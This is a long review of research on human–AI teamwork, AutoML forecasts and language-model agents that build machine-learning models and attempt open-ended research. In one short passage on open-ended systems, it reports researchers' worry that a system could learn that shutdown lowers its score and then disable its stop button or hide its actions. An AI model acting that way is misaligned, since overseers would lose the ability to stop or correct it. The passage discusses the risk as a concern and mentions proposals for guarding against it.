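Overreliance is more likely when the error is hard to see, when people have no answer of their own, or when checking takes effort. The chatbot's wrong answers met all three conditions, because each was the answer a hurried person would have found plausible anyway. So the nurse may lose trust in the model after it misses a frail man who she knew would return, and still accept its mistakes about patients she knows little about.

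Giving people more control can reduce their aversion to an algorithm without improving the result. *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) cites one study in which people were more willing to use an algorithm if they could adjust its output, and another in which human adjustments tended to introduce errors. A hospital that measured only how often staff used its model would count the increased use as a success and miss the errors.

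### Results across many experiments

Single experiments can't show which outcome is typical. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well the two did together. To compare results across different tasks, the paper used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

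People with an AI system did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On average, an organisation that cared only about the measured score should have let the better one work alone. The results varied enormously between experiments, however, so this average is a poor guide to any particular case.

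Results differed significantly by type of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the person and model together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). They did better than either alone when creating something open-ended, such as a text or an image (*g* = +0.19), but this gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero, since only 34 of the 370 results came from such tasks.

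Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is more naturally divided between a person and a system. For example, a person can supply the idea for an illustration while the system fills in the routine detail. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the system each made the whole decision, and the person then had to choose between two complete answers, as the nurse does when she disagrees with a score.

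It mattered even more who was better alone. If people were better, the pair beat both of its members, with a *g* of 0.46, but if the AI system was better, the pair did worse than the system, at −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same screen design and an equally accurate system for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI system alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
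| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the system. This is plausible, but simple arithmetic could account for part of the pattern. Suppose the nurse accepts 40% of good corrections and 20% of bad ones. In the original example, where the model is better than she is, she scores 84 with its advice, one point less than the model alone. If their solo scores are swapped, so that she scores 85 alone, the same acceptance rates give her 86 with advice, one point more than she scores alone. She judges advice equally well in both cases, but she usually keeps her own answer, and in the second case that answer is more often right.

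Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference on average, which matches what Bansal and colleagues found about explanations. People don't always help with unfamiliar cases either, though they might be expected to help most there. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI systems, reports that Liu and colleagues ran a 2021 experiment on three tasks with cases unlike those in the model's training data, and that people working with the model did not outperform the model alone.

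Part of the disappointing average may come from how researchers designed the experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the same papers and found that most gave participants little chance to learn, for example from feedback on whether each decision had been right. Experiments that gave such feedback showed somewhat better results for the pair, though the difference was tentative. Bansal's workers received feedback after every review, but the nurse has to wait a month to find out whether a patient returns. If she arranged help and he stayed at home, she still can't tell whether the high score was wrong or the help worked.

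The newest evidence does not continue an improvement seen in studies from 2022 and 2023. *Confirmation bias* notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall loss or gain when they looked only at those studies, which gave some reason to hope that newer systems would make better partners. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) collected 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. People with such a system again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but the pair again did worse than its better member alone (*g* = −0.35). Leaving out unusual experiments reduced that loss to −0.20.

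The second figure comes from only 54 of the 451 experiments in the analysis, because most did not measure how the AI system performed alone. The others can show that the system helped people, but not whether people improved on the system's performance. The estimated gain over people alone may be too high, since smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when researchers publish successes more readily than failures.

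AI agents did nearly all the work of this analysis, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and so did a second agent built on another company's model. The second agent agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes it checked. These results are reassuring, but the samples were small, and the researchers call for larger independent checks.

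In the new analysis, unlike the earlier one, explanations are associated with a larger gain over people working alone. This doesn't contradict Bansal's experiment. If the system is usually better than the person, an explanation that makes people follow the system's advice more often will raise their scores, even if they get no better at recognising its mistakes.

### Whether high-stakes tools should have to be better than people

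Zerilli and colleagues wrote before most of these experiments and drew mainly on research on automation in aircraft, vehicles and industry. They argue that, with some exceptions, nobody should use an algorithm for a high-stakes decision unless it is "significantly 'better than human'" at that decision. Their reason is complacency, which they say affects experts as much as beginners and which training does little to prevent. They therefore recommend that designers choose systems with which complacency does not arise or does no harm. They say it doesn't arise with an obviously poor tool, because nobody trusts it. With a tool much better than people it hardly matters, since even a person who approves everything will be approving good decisions. They see the danger in tools that people trust but that still need human supervision.

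Zerilli and colleagues' claim that poor tools keep people alert holds only if people can see that the tool is poor. The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiment was wrong about half the time, and people who consulted it still followed most of its wrong answers. Complacency also appeared in the 1993 flight simulator experiment, even among people whose automation caught only 56% of faults. Zerilli and colleagues do limit their claim to "patently" suboptimal tools, but a language model can give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so a hospital can't assume that a mediocre chatbot will keep its staff alert.

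The evidence for the other end of the scale is better. When AI systems outperformed people, the pair usually did worse than the system alone, so letting a person overrule the system tended to make the results worse. But Zerilli and colleagues sometimes treat "better than human" as if it meant "nearly perfect". One of their examples is software that predicted 75% of US Supreme Court rulings correctly, while a group of legal experts predicted 60%. Approving whatever the software predicts would give better results than asking the experts, but one prediction in four would still be wrong, and nobody would be checking for errors.

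The standard is also too strict as a rule for advice. The system that classified birds was right less often than people were, but with its help their accuracy rose from 81% to 90%. A less accurate adviser can be valuable if it makes different mistakes and people can tell when to listen. Zerilli and colleagues partly accept this. They allow weaker tools, with great caution, where the software can use information that people can't, as in predicting reoffending from large databases. Experiments found that people and software complemented each other most clearly when people performed better alone than the software did, so this exception may cover many of the cases where advice is most useful.

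Before deciding whether anyone should use the model, it would make more sense for the hospital to compare the decisions of nurses using the model, nurses working without it, and the model alone. The hospital should compare both their accuracy and how many patients in serious danger were missed in each case.

Zerilli and colleagues favour dividing a decision into parts and giving software only the parts it does better than people, which it then does without human involvement. This has some support, but only three experiments in the 2024 analysis divided the work in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could have been due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results for people and software together, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the two did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that dividing the work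 caused the improvement, since the experiments that did so may have differed in other ways.

Zerilli and colleagues describe a plan by New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, a public body that pays for treatment after accidents, to use software to process claims. The corporation receives about two million claims a year and accepts about 96% of them. The software, trained on 12 million old claims, would check that a claim was complete, identify the type of accident and estimate how likely staff would be to accept the claim. It could approve a simple claim, such as stitches for a cut, but could never reject one. Staff would decide any doubtful claim from the beginning rather than confirm a recommendation.

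The plan lets the software approve but not reject, because a wrong approval costs the public some money, while a wrong rejection could leave an injured person without treatment. The hospital could do the same by letting its software book extra help for patients but never turn anyone down. That would work only if the hospital had enough home visits, because otherwise each automatic booking would leave one fewer for the patients whose files the nurse had not yet opened.

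## A 2022 forecast of human roles beside autonomous learning systems

New Zealand's plan for accident claims divided the work according to what software could do at the time. Such a division has to change as software becomes more capable. Khuat and colleagues tried to predict how the division of work would change for the people who build and use learning systems.

Khuat and colleagues compare AutoML to computer chess. Mac Hack, a program from the late 1960s, relied on about 50 rules of thumb and was little threat to the best human players. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but people had given it a database of openings, and grandmasters adjusted it between games. In 2017, AlphaZero learned by playing against itself with almost no human input. Strong players have since studied its unusual moves, so people who once taught chess programs now learn from them. Khuat and colleagues ask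 whether AutoML will also come to give people more insight into building models than it receives from them.

### The three steps

The forecast starts with the AutoML of 2022, which needed people in all five phases of the workflow. The next step is a system that does everything itself once a person has defined the problem. The last step is a system that can also work out much of the problem's context. This table shows whether each phase needs people.

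| Phase | AutoML in 2022 | Full automation of well-defined problems | Open-ended settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem formulation and context understanding | Needed | Needed | Partly needed |
| Data engineering | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Model development | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Deployment | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Monitoring and maintenance | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |

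"Not needed" means that the system can produce a reasonable model and keep it working without help. People may still improve the model, and Khuat and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to give up oversight. "Partly needed" applies to the first phase because a machine might learn to understand the context of a problem, but people would still choose which problem to solve. A machine that chose its own problems would need goals of its own, which Khuat and colleagues consider science fiction.

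In 2022, only a few products came close to the middle column. The makers of DataRobot and its competitor, H2O's Driverless AI, claimed to automate the whole workflow, but Khuat and colleagues advised against leaving a project to such tools without oversight. They expected progress to come from better search, helped by experience from earlier problems. Auto-sklearn already did this, though results across the field had been inconsistent. Khuat and colleagues thought monitoring and maintenance had the furthest to go of the four technical phases, because most tools were still built for data that does not change.

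### Human roles when the problem is well defined

In the middle column, the hospital's data scientist works with the nurses to decide what counts as a readmission, which mistakes matter most and what information is worth collecting, and she no longer guides the search for a model. Khuat and colleagues compare defining the problem in this way to building a sandbox for the machine to play in. The definition has to be sound, because a mistake in it would pass directly into the finished model, and people would have fewer chances to notice it with nobody building the model by hand.

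End users could build their own models. For example, a nurse who wanted a model she could understand would tick a box, and the software would exclude types of model that are hard to explain. Khuat and colleagues cite research suggesting that users could already build models for their own data, but they call the results preliminary and note that the models were basic.

People would also supervise the system, checking that its models were fair and lawful and that the measure of success worked as intended. They would need to be able to review every choice the system had made. Anyone with useful knowledge could improve the result. A technician might narrow the range of settings, while a nurse might approve or reject a proposed model. The software would treat the nurse's answer like the result of one more trial in its search.

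Khuat and colleagues expect people to remain legally responsible, because a system that solves a problem someone else defined still only carries out instructions. They compare it to an autopilot, whose manufacturer may be liable if it breaks, while the pilot is responsible for the flight. They conclude that users will insist on seeing how a system works so they can defend relying on it.

Finally, people could learn from the system. The Go champion Lee Sedol reportedly played better after studying the moves the program AlphaGo had made against him. If the system in a modelling project repeatedly discarded the answers a survey was designed to collect, the team could look for better information in subjects the survey had neglected.

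### Human roles in open-ended settings

In an open-ended setting, goals and circumstances can change in ways nobody planned for. A system that manages investments might have to compare neighbourhoods for buying property one day and forecast energy prices the next. If it learned that a client preferred environmentally friendly suburbs, it could use that knowledge when choosing energy companies, which would not happen with a separate model for each task.

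Khuat and colleagues expect people to describe such problems loosely. Someone might enter "prediction", "bushfire" and "USA", and the system would find relevant public data and perhaps start from a model it had built for Australia. An investor might ask it only to "maximise money in one year" and let it choose the intermediate goals. The system would then have to infer or ask how much she can afford to lose and which investments she would refuse on principle.

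The relationship would become more like collaboration. Khuat and colleagues describe Dreamcatcher, a design program from Autodesk. A furniture designer enters a chair's materials, function and cost, and the program generates many designs. It adapts them as she says what she likes and dislikes, and she decides whether to approve the final product. They add that human intervention might even make a capable system's results worse, which is consistent with the experiments in which people overruled a model that outperformed them.

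The 2022 forecast also includes new jobs for people. "Explainers" would interpret a system's behaviour for others, for example by telling insurers and the police why a self-driving car had crashed. "Sustainers" would look for harmful results, unfairness and misuse of private data. Outside auditors might also check the system.

An autonomous learning system would probably run all the time to keep its knowledge of the world up to date, so people would have to monitor it in real time and be able to stop it. A stop button may not be enough. Some researchers worry that a system pursuing a goal could learn that being shut down lowers its score, and then disable the button or hide what it was doing. One proposal is a button that moves the system into a simulated world, where it would keep running without affecting the real one.

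Since a person may intervene too late, Khuat and colleagues also expect more rigorous testing, including systems that continually check themselves for errors. They caution that a test suite is limited by which failures its designers anticipate.

Lastly, people would have to convey their values to the system. It might offer several solutions, let people vote on them, and learn from the votes. But values differ between cultures and within organisations, and Khuat and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to build them in. They expect society to argue over whether the designer, the developer, the user or nobody is to blame when such a system causes harm.

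Several of these roles are recommendations as much as predictions. If companies built systems that nobody could supervise, the forecast of human supervision would be wrong, but supervision would still be good advice. Xu, Dainoff and colleagues (2021) reviewed about 890 papers from the previous ten years in *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems* and also concluded that a human must be the ultimate decision maker. But they warn that people may not have the final say in unexpected situations unless developers design for it.

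### Opportunities and risks

Most of these roles could bring both benefits and harm.

| Role | Opportunity | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Defining problems or stating goals loosely | More time for work that depends on knowing the setting | The system meets the stated goal in a harmful way |
| Building one's own models | Models for problems that no specialist has time for | Nobody with training checks the result |
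| Adding knowledge and values | Models that reflect experience missing from the data | People add their own mistakes and prejudices |
| Learning from the system | New methods and discoveries | People adopt a pattern that is only a coincidence |
| Supervising, testing and stopping the system | Fewer harmful results | People notice too late, or only think they are in control |
| Remaining legally responsible | A strong reason to demand transparency | Blame for decisions that nobody could follow |

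Khuat and colleagues illustrate the benefit of adding knowledge with a study on predicting deaths in intensive care. A program converted patient data into simple rules, each describing a group of patients. Clinicians, who didn't need to understand machine learning, judged whether patients in each group were more or less likely to die than patients overall. The researchers compared these judgements with the data and built a new model that gave less weight to the rules where the two differed most.

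This is a promising way to use a nurse's experience, but it assumes that clinicians are usually right when they disagree with the data. If the data had shown something clinicians didn't know, this method would have weakened the rule they could have learned from. A hospital that wanted to learn from its system would need to investigate the largest disagreements before deciding whether to trust the clinicians or the data.

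A model can discriminate without anyone intending it, as an example from Xerox shows. Khuat and colleagues report that the company used a model to predict how long employees would stay. One of its main findings was that those with long commutes left sooner. Hiring people who lived nearby could have kept staff longer, but managers realised that the offices were in a wealthy area and that poorer employees lived further away, so they removed commuting time from the model. An automatic search would probably have kept it, because it improved the predictions.

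The health-budget model, which reduced infections by letting infected people die, shows the risk of stating a goal incompletely. Managers could delete the misleading information in Xerox's model, but no change to the health-budget model's data would have fixed its goal. A more capable search would be more likely to find the harmful solution.

### Whether context understanding would come last

The order of the steps depends on the assumption that machines would master the four technical phases before they could understand context. Khuat and colleagues give several reasons for this assumption. Computers had advanced most in games such as chess and Go, where the rules never change and a program can measure its success. Self-driving cars still had trouble with unpredictable roads. Datasets also leave out much of what people know about their subjects. In a 2021 interview that the review quotes,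 the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan said that "for the foreseeable future" computers would not match people at reasoning abstractly about real-world situations.

These are good reasons to think context understanding will be difficult, but they don't show that the other phases can do without it. The Xerox managers were doing data engineering when they used their knowledge of the area to decide which data the model should have. Khuat and colleagues themselves write that choosing useful features depends heavily on context, and that detecting bias automatically may require a machine to understand context. People could supply this knowledge when they define the problem, but only if they know in advance what will matter. The managers apparently recognised the problem with commuting time only after the model had used it. It is therefore doubtful that data engineering belongs under "not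 needed" in the middle column, and automation may not advance through the phases in such a tidy order.

The assumption would be wrong if a system could understand context but still needed people for technical work. For example, given a vague request and the hospital's raw records, a system might realise that returns for planned chemotherapy should not count and ask about deaths after discharge, yet be unable to keep the finished model accurate. If systems improved at understanding context and at the technical phases together, that would be weaker evidence against the assumed order.

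A fair test would need constraints that the system could not have read about. The researchers could give it problems from several real organisations, involving facts that only the staff knew, and see whether it asked the right questions, since a definition that only sounded sensible would be weak evidence.

### Whether machines would need explicit reasoning

Khuat and colleagues suggest that a machine may need explicit reasoning and symbolic knowledge to understand context. Symbolic knowledge consists of concepts and rules that a program can combine using logic, such as "chemotherapy is planned" and "a planned return does not mean that the discharge came too early". Khuat and colleagues compare ordinary machine learning to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes as fast, intuitive thinking, and suggest that understanding a new context may require the slow, deliberate kind.

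One example in the forecast is a program that predicts people's economic class from their spending, with a separate dataset for each country. For a new country, the program could start from the model that worked for a similar one. But if the new dataset listed income instead of spending, its earlier experience would help little. A program with some knowledge of economics could connect income, spending and household debt, and adapt its model.

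Explicit knowledge might also reduce the need for data. People understand that jumping off a skyscraper is dangerous without seeing many examples, but a learning program usually needs far more. Training can also be so expensive that developers leave mistakes uncorrected. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, cost about $4 million to train. The developers later found that some of the test data overlapped with the training data, but they did not retrain the model because of the cost.

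The review describes a long dispute over how much human expertise machines need. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, wrote in 2019 that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Two Go-playing programs support his view. The first AlphaGo studied games by human experts before playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and no human games, and could beat the best players within days.

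Others reply that every successful AI system has "required substantial amounts of human ingenuity", for example in designing its network and its training. They also point to mistakes that no person would make. One image-recognition system for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with a few white stickers for a 45 mph speed limit sign.

The two sides are partly discussing different phases of the workflow. AlphaGo Zero learned to play without human advice, but people gave it the rules, a description of the board and the definition of winning. Its success is strong evidence that computation can replace expertise in model development, but much weaker evidence about problem formulation, because in a hospital someone must first define what counts as success.

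The review also contains evidence against relying on explicit rules. In predicting chemical toxicity, expert knowledge failed to improve on learning from data. People also know many things they can't put into words. To turn left, a cyclist first steers slightly right, but most cyclists do this without knowing it and couldn't state the rule for a programmer.

Khuat and colleagues want symbolic reasoning to complement learning from data, but they acknowledge that much of the field finds this approach unattractive. They also allow that a complex enough system might develop similar abilities without anyone designing them in, and they do not endorse any particular route.

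Under the strong version of the assumption, engineers must build in a separate store of concepts and rules. This version would fail if a network that learned from data alone could handle unfamiliar problems at least as well as systems with such a store. The weaker version requires only that a machine reason step by step in some form. A network that learned to work through a problem in words would refute the strong version but support the weaker one.

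### Whether freed labour would go into oversight

Khuat and colleagues expect people whose technical work disappears to spend more of their time checking systems. They cite a 2018 survey of AutoML, which found that as software took over model development, people had already begun moving to auditing results, defining problems, collecting data and deploying models. They extend this shift to open-ended systems and predict that most of the freed labour will go into reducing risk. On that basis, they conclude that the technology could be safe despite the many dangers they list.

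This assumption has the weakest support because it concerns what employers will do, while the review argues mainly from what systems will need. A hospital that saves a data scientist's time could have her check models more carefully, but it could also have her build more models, or it could eliminate her job. The 2018 survey also described people moving to several kinds of work, not only auditing.

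Even if people spend more hours on oversight in total, each model may get less attention. Suppose a team builds four models a year and spends 100 hours checking each, for a total of 400 hours. If automation lets the team build 40 models a year and it doubles its checking to 800 hours, each model gets only 20 hours. Checking all 40 as carefully as before would take 4,000 hours.

To test the assumption, researchers would have to record how many hours organisations spend on checking before and after they automate, both in total and per model or important decision. A fall in the total would be direct evidence against the assumption. If the total rose but the time per model fell, the prediction would be literally correct but would no longer support the claim that more oversight makes the technology safer.

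Hours spent on oversight also don't measure how well people check. Endsley's research on oversight, which Khuat and colleagues cite, suggests that people notice less as a system becomes more reliable. Researchers could test this by planting known errors in a sample of models and counting how many the reviewers find. If organisations spent more time on oversight and reviewers still missed more of the errors, labour would have shifted as forecast, but without providing the protection that Khuat and colleagues hoped for.

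## Language-model agents carry out the whole workflow, 2023 to 2026

Khuat and colleagues expected full automation to come mainly from better search over models and settings. From 2023, researchers instead tried having a language model write and run the code for a modelling project, as a data scientist would. The first tests were small. MLAgentBench (2023) had 13 tasks, most of them in a single file of code, according to *FML-bench* (2025), another set of research tasks. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that its Claude models led about a quarter of the company's research and development.

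### How a modelling agent works

A language model only produces text, so an agent needs a surrounding program that runs its code and returns the results. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, describe one such program, which the company Weco AI released in 2024. It works in a loop:

1. A person describes the task in plain language, including what to predict and how to score the predictions. AIDE adds a short preview of the data, such as the number of rows and the names of the columns.
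2. The language model writes a brief plan and then a complete program that carries it out.
3. AIDE runs the program and gets back either a score or an error message.
4. It stores the program and its result in a tree, in which each branch leads from one program to a revised version of it.
5. A fixed rule chooses what to do next. AIDE first collects several independent drafts. If one of them crashed, the model tries to repair it, up to a limited number of times. Otherwise the model improves the program with the best score, making one change at a time so that the effect of each change is visible.

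AIDE stops after a set number of attempts and returns the program with the best score. *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025), which presents charts for following such runs, used 30 attempts.

In an invented example, the hospital's data scientist gives AIDE a table of past stays and asks it to predict whether patients will be readmitted within 30 days. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

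| Attempt | Starts from | Step | What the program does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Draft | Trains boosted trees on every column | Error: cannot read the dates |
| 2 | Nothing | Draft | Trains a simple statistical model on age and diagnosis | 0.63 |
| 3 | Attempt 1 | Debug | Converts the dates into numbers | 0.66 |
| 4 | Attempt 3 | Improve | Adds the day of the week of discharge | 0.67 |
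| 5 | Attempt 4 | Improve | Switches to a neural network | 0.64 |
| 6 | Attempt 4 | Improve | Adds the patient's total bill for the year | 0.91 |

If a fifth attempt scores worse than the fourth, AIDE goes back to the fourth and tries something else. It gives the model only a summary of earlier attempts and their scores. Many other agents keep the whole history of their work in the text the model reads, which eventually becomes too long.

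Attempt 6's apparent breakthrough comes from the yearly bill, which includes the cost of the return stay, and nobody could know that cost at discharge. This is data leakage, and AIDE's rule makes it worse by building every later improvement on the leaking program. A capable model might avoid the column because its training data covers leakage, but the preview shows only the column's name, and someone in the accounts office would have to explain which costs it covers.

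### Searching programs instead of settings

Jiang and colleagues write the agent's problem as a formula that resembles the one for Auto-WEKA:

$$s^{*} = \underset{s \in \mathcal{S}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ h(s)$$

Here *s* is one program, *h*(*s*) is its score and *s*\* is the program with the highest score. The main difference from Auto-WEKA is that $\mathcal{S}$ contains any program the language model could write, while Auto-WEKA searched a list of algorithms and settings that its developers had fixed. Auto-WEKA also chose its next trial by Bayesian optimisation, whereas AIDE relies on what the language model has learned from text about which changes tend to help.

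The day of the week, used in attempt 4, is Khuat and colleagues' example of a feature that takes human knowledge. AutoML software can create such a feature only if a developer has included that step among its options. A language model can suggest it without anyone having planned for it, because the model was trained on a great deal of text about hospitals and weekends.

People therefore no longer have to define the search space, a decision they kept under AutoML. They still choose the score and provide the rule for selecting the next program. Developers have tried several such rules. *ReX-MLE* (2025), a benchmark of medical imaging tasks, describes two alternatives to AIDE. ML-Master pursues several lines of work and divides its attempts between promising programs and untried strategies. R&D-Agent has one component that proposes directions and another that repairs and refines the code.

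Jiang and colleagues compared AIDE with older methods on 16 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where organisations publish data and people compete to make the most accurate predictions. All 16 used tables of data.

| Method | Share of human competitors beaten, on average |
|---|---|
| AIDE with GPT-4 Turbo | 51% |
| A person using ChatGPT | 41% |
| H2O's AutoML software | 35% |
| AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent | 32% |

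AIDE's results varied widely, from beating 13% of competitors in one contest to 92% in another. The company that makes AIDE also ran the comparison, and gave the AutoML software only ten minutes to search in each competition. Still, the comparison shows that an agent could compete with AutoML on the kind of data AutoML handled best. An agent can also combine the two approaches by writing a program that calls AutoML software or a pretrained model such as TabPFN.

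### MLE-bench

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), developed at OpenAI, is a larger test of agents, built from 75 Kaggle competitions involving text, images, sound and tables. Engineers selected these by hand from 586 candidates, according to *AutoMLGen* (2025), a paper that introduces another agent. For each competition, the agent receives the original problem description and the training data, and has 24 hours to produce a file of predictions. The benchmark's software scores the file on data held back from the agent and works out where that score would have placed on the competition's leaderboard.

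The main result is the share of competitions in which the agent would have won a medal. Kaggle awards medals by rank, and the cut-off depends on the number of teams. With 1,000 teams or more, the top 10% receive at least a bronze, while with fewer than 100 teams the top 40% do. The first results, from October 2024, were these:

| Surrounding program | Language model | Valid file | Better than the median competitor | Medal |
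|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | 82.8% | 29.4% | 16.9% |
| AIDE | GPT-4o | 54.9% | 14.4% | 8.7% |
| AIDE | Llama 3.1 | 27.3% | 6.7% | 3.0% |
| OpenHands | GPT-4o | 52.0% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| MLAB | GPT-4o | 44.3% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

Even the best combination failed to produce a valid file in about one competition in six. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) concludes from AIDE's success that the surrounding program matters as much as the model's intelligence. The figures give this some support. Replacing MLAB with AIDE raised the medal rate about elevenfold with GPT-4o, and replacing Llama 3.1 with o1-preview raised it five- to sixfold with AIDE.

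Agents have improved since then. In October 2025, *The FM Agent* (2025) reported that its agent topped the leaderboard in 33 of the 75 competitions. That figure comes from the agent's developers and counts first places instead of medals, so it can't be compared directly with the 16.9%. Language models have become much more capable in the year since, so current agents probably do better.

Part of any agent's success may come from memory, because the competitions were public and a language model may have read about the winning solutions during training. Chan and colleagues investigated this possibility, which researchers call contamination.

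### Which decisions the benchmark makes in advance

An agent that wins a medal has not carried out the whole machine-learning workflow. The competition's organisers and OpenAI have already made many of the decisions:

| Phase | Decided in advance | Left to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problem formulation and context understanding | The question, the right answer in each past case, the measure of success | Reading the description correctly |
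| Data engineering | Which records to collect, which ones to hold back for the final test | Cleaning the data, creating features, choosing how to test its own attempts |
| Model development | The time limit | The type of model, its settings, when to stop |
| Deployment | The format of the predictions | Producing the file |
| Monitoring and maintenance | Not part of the test | Nothing |

In the invented hospital example, somebody would already have decided which returns count as readmissions and how to count patients who died. An agent could win a gold medal using a definition that gave the hospital the wrong readmission rate. The held-back data do protect against some mistakes. They would expose an agent that relied on the yearly bill, but only if an organiser had thought to remove that column from the test set.

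*FML-bench* makes a different criticism of MLE-bench. It argues that much of the work consists of managing data, organising experiments and formatting the submission, which may draw attention away from whether an agent understands machine learning. This objection is fair if the aim is to test scientific ability. But a hospital also needs someone to do this work, and the data scientists Crisan and Fiore-Gartland interviewed spent much of their time on it.

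### Research questions without a known answer

Research often has no ready-made score, because part of the work is deciding what evidence would settle the question. Some developers have tested their agents by sending AI-written papers to conferences for blind review. In 2025, a system called AI Scientist-v2 produced three papers for a workshop, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is weak evidence. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice had two committees review the same submissions, and the results implied that about half the accepted papers would be rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes.

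Kirgis and colleagues instead found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS but had not yet made them public. They gave an agent the central question of each paper, and a member of each team reviewed the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the teams' findings, and each reviewer had spent months on the same problem.

One question was about the personas that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the earlier data given to a pretrained model for tables, such as TabPFN. A hospital would need such a detector in the monitoring phase to learn when its new patients differed from earlier ones. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, additional money for computing, and full access to the web.

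The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The researchers intervened only to patch a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve of their collaborators, and nine of the eleven who answered the question about errors had predicted that the agents would get stuck on ones they couldn't resolve.

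Both reviewers nevertheless rejected the papers, giving one a score of 2 out of 6 and the other a 1. They found some minor results interesting, but neither paper made much progress on its question.

The agents' most serious failure was misjudging how much evidence a conclusion needs. Their first ideas resembled those of the human teams, but they tested these ideas on small sets of hand-picked or artificial data and dropped them after poor results. The agent working on tables rejected all six approaches it considered within 14 hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could work, a conclusion that its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap". The other agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

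The agents were also poor at judging which criticisms mattered. They could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although answering the criticism required new data or a new approach. Neither agent started over, even though both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. The AI reviewer may not have been a good judge either, since it saw only bad papers and might have rejected good ones too.

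The agents also failed to follow instructions that required little judgement. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, and one agent never used the paid review it had been told to get. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents lost track of such instructions as they condensed their records over several days.

A second test on the question about tables used GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex, OpenAI's software for running agents. This agent found a dataset in which the population had really changed, a clear improvement on the artificial changes in the first test. But its experiments were still too small, and it spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying ideas.

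The evidence covers only two research questions. The reviewers were co-authors of the study, had already answered the questions in their own way, and knew that an AI system had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that several of them are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves without limit. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have encouraged the weak negative results. More time would probably not have changed the outcome much, because the main objections were to the agents' choice of data and experiments. A more capable model might change it, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test several.

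The result contrasts sharply with agents' performance when the answer already exists. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which a system must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had almost no room left to improve.

### Anthropic's index of automated research

AI companies can observe how agents affect the daily work of hundreds of researchers, which outside tests can't. In September 2026, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research institute, that runs from AL0 to AL5. Raj, in *AI is now building AI* (2026), and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* give these definitions:

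| Level | What the AI system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | All the work |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of the work | Direct it closely |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task, from a high-level request | Supervise |
| AL5 | Finds a problem, decides what to do, then builds, tests and deploys a solution | Nothing |

Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, so people still closely directed roughly two-thirds of it. Anthropic found no area of its research at AL5.

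To rate the tasks, Anthropic examined internal records of its work, including staff messages on Slack. Because it was rating its own product, it might have overestimated Claude's part in the work. The records may also leave out what people did away from the keyboard. Independent raters could check the ratings by scoring a sample of the same tasks. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its data comparable to what its own employees have.

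Work records avoid some of the problems of staff surveys. METR (2026), which tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to estimate such effects accurately. In another survey, Anthropic found that most of its employees used Claude frequently but could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. This is consistent with the 26%, since a person still supervises at AL4.

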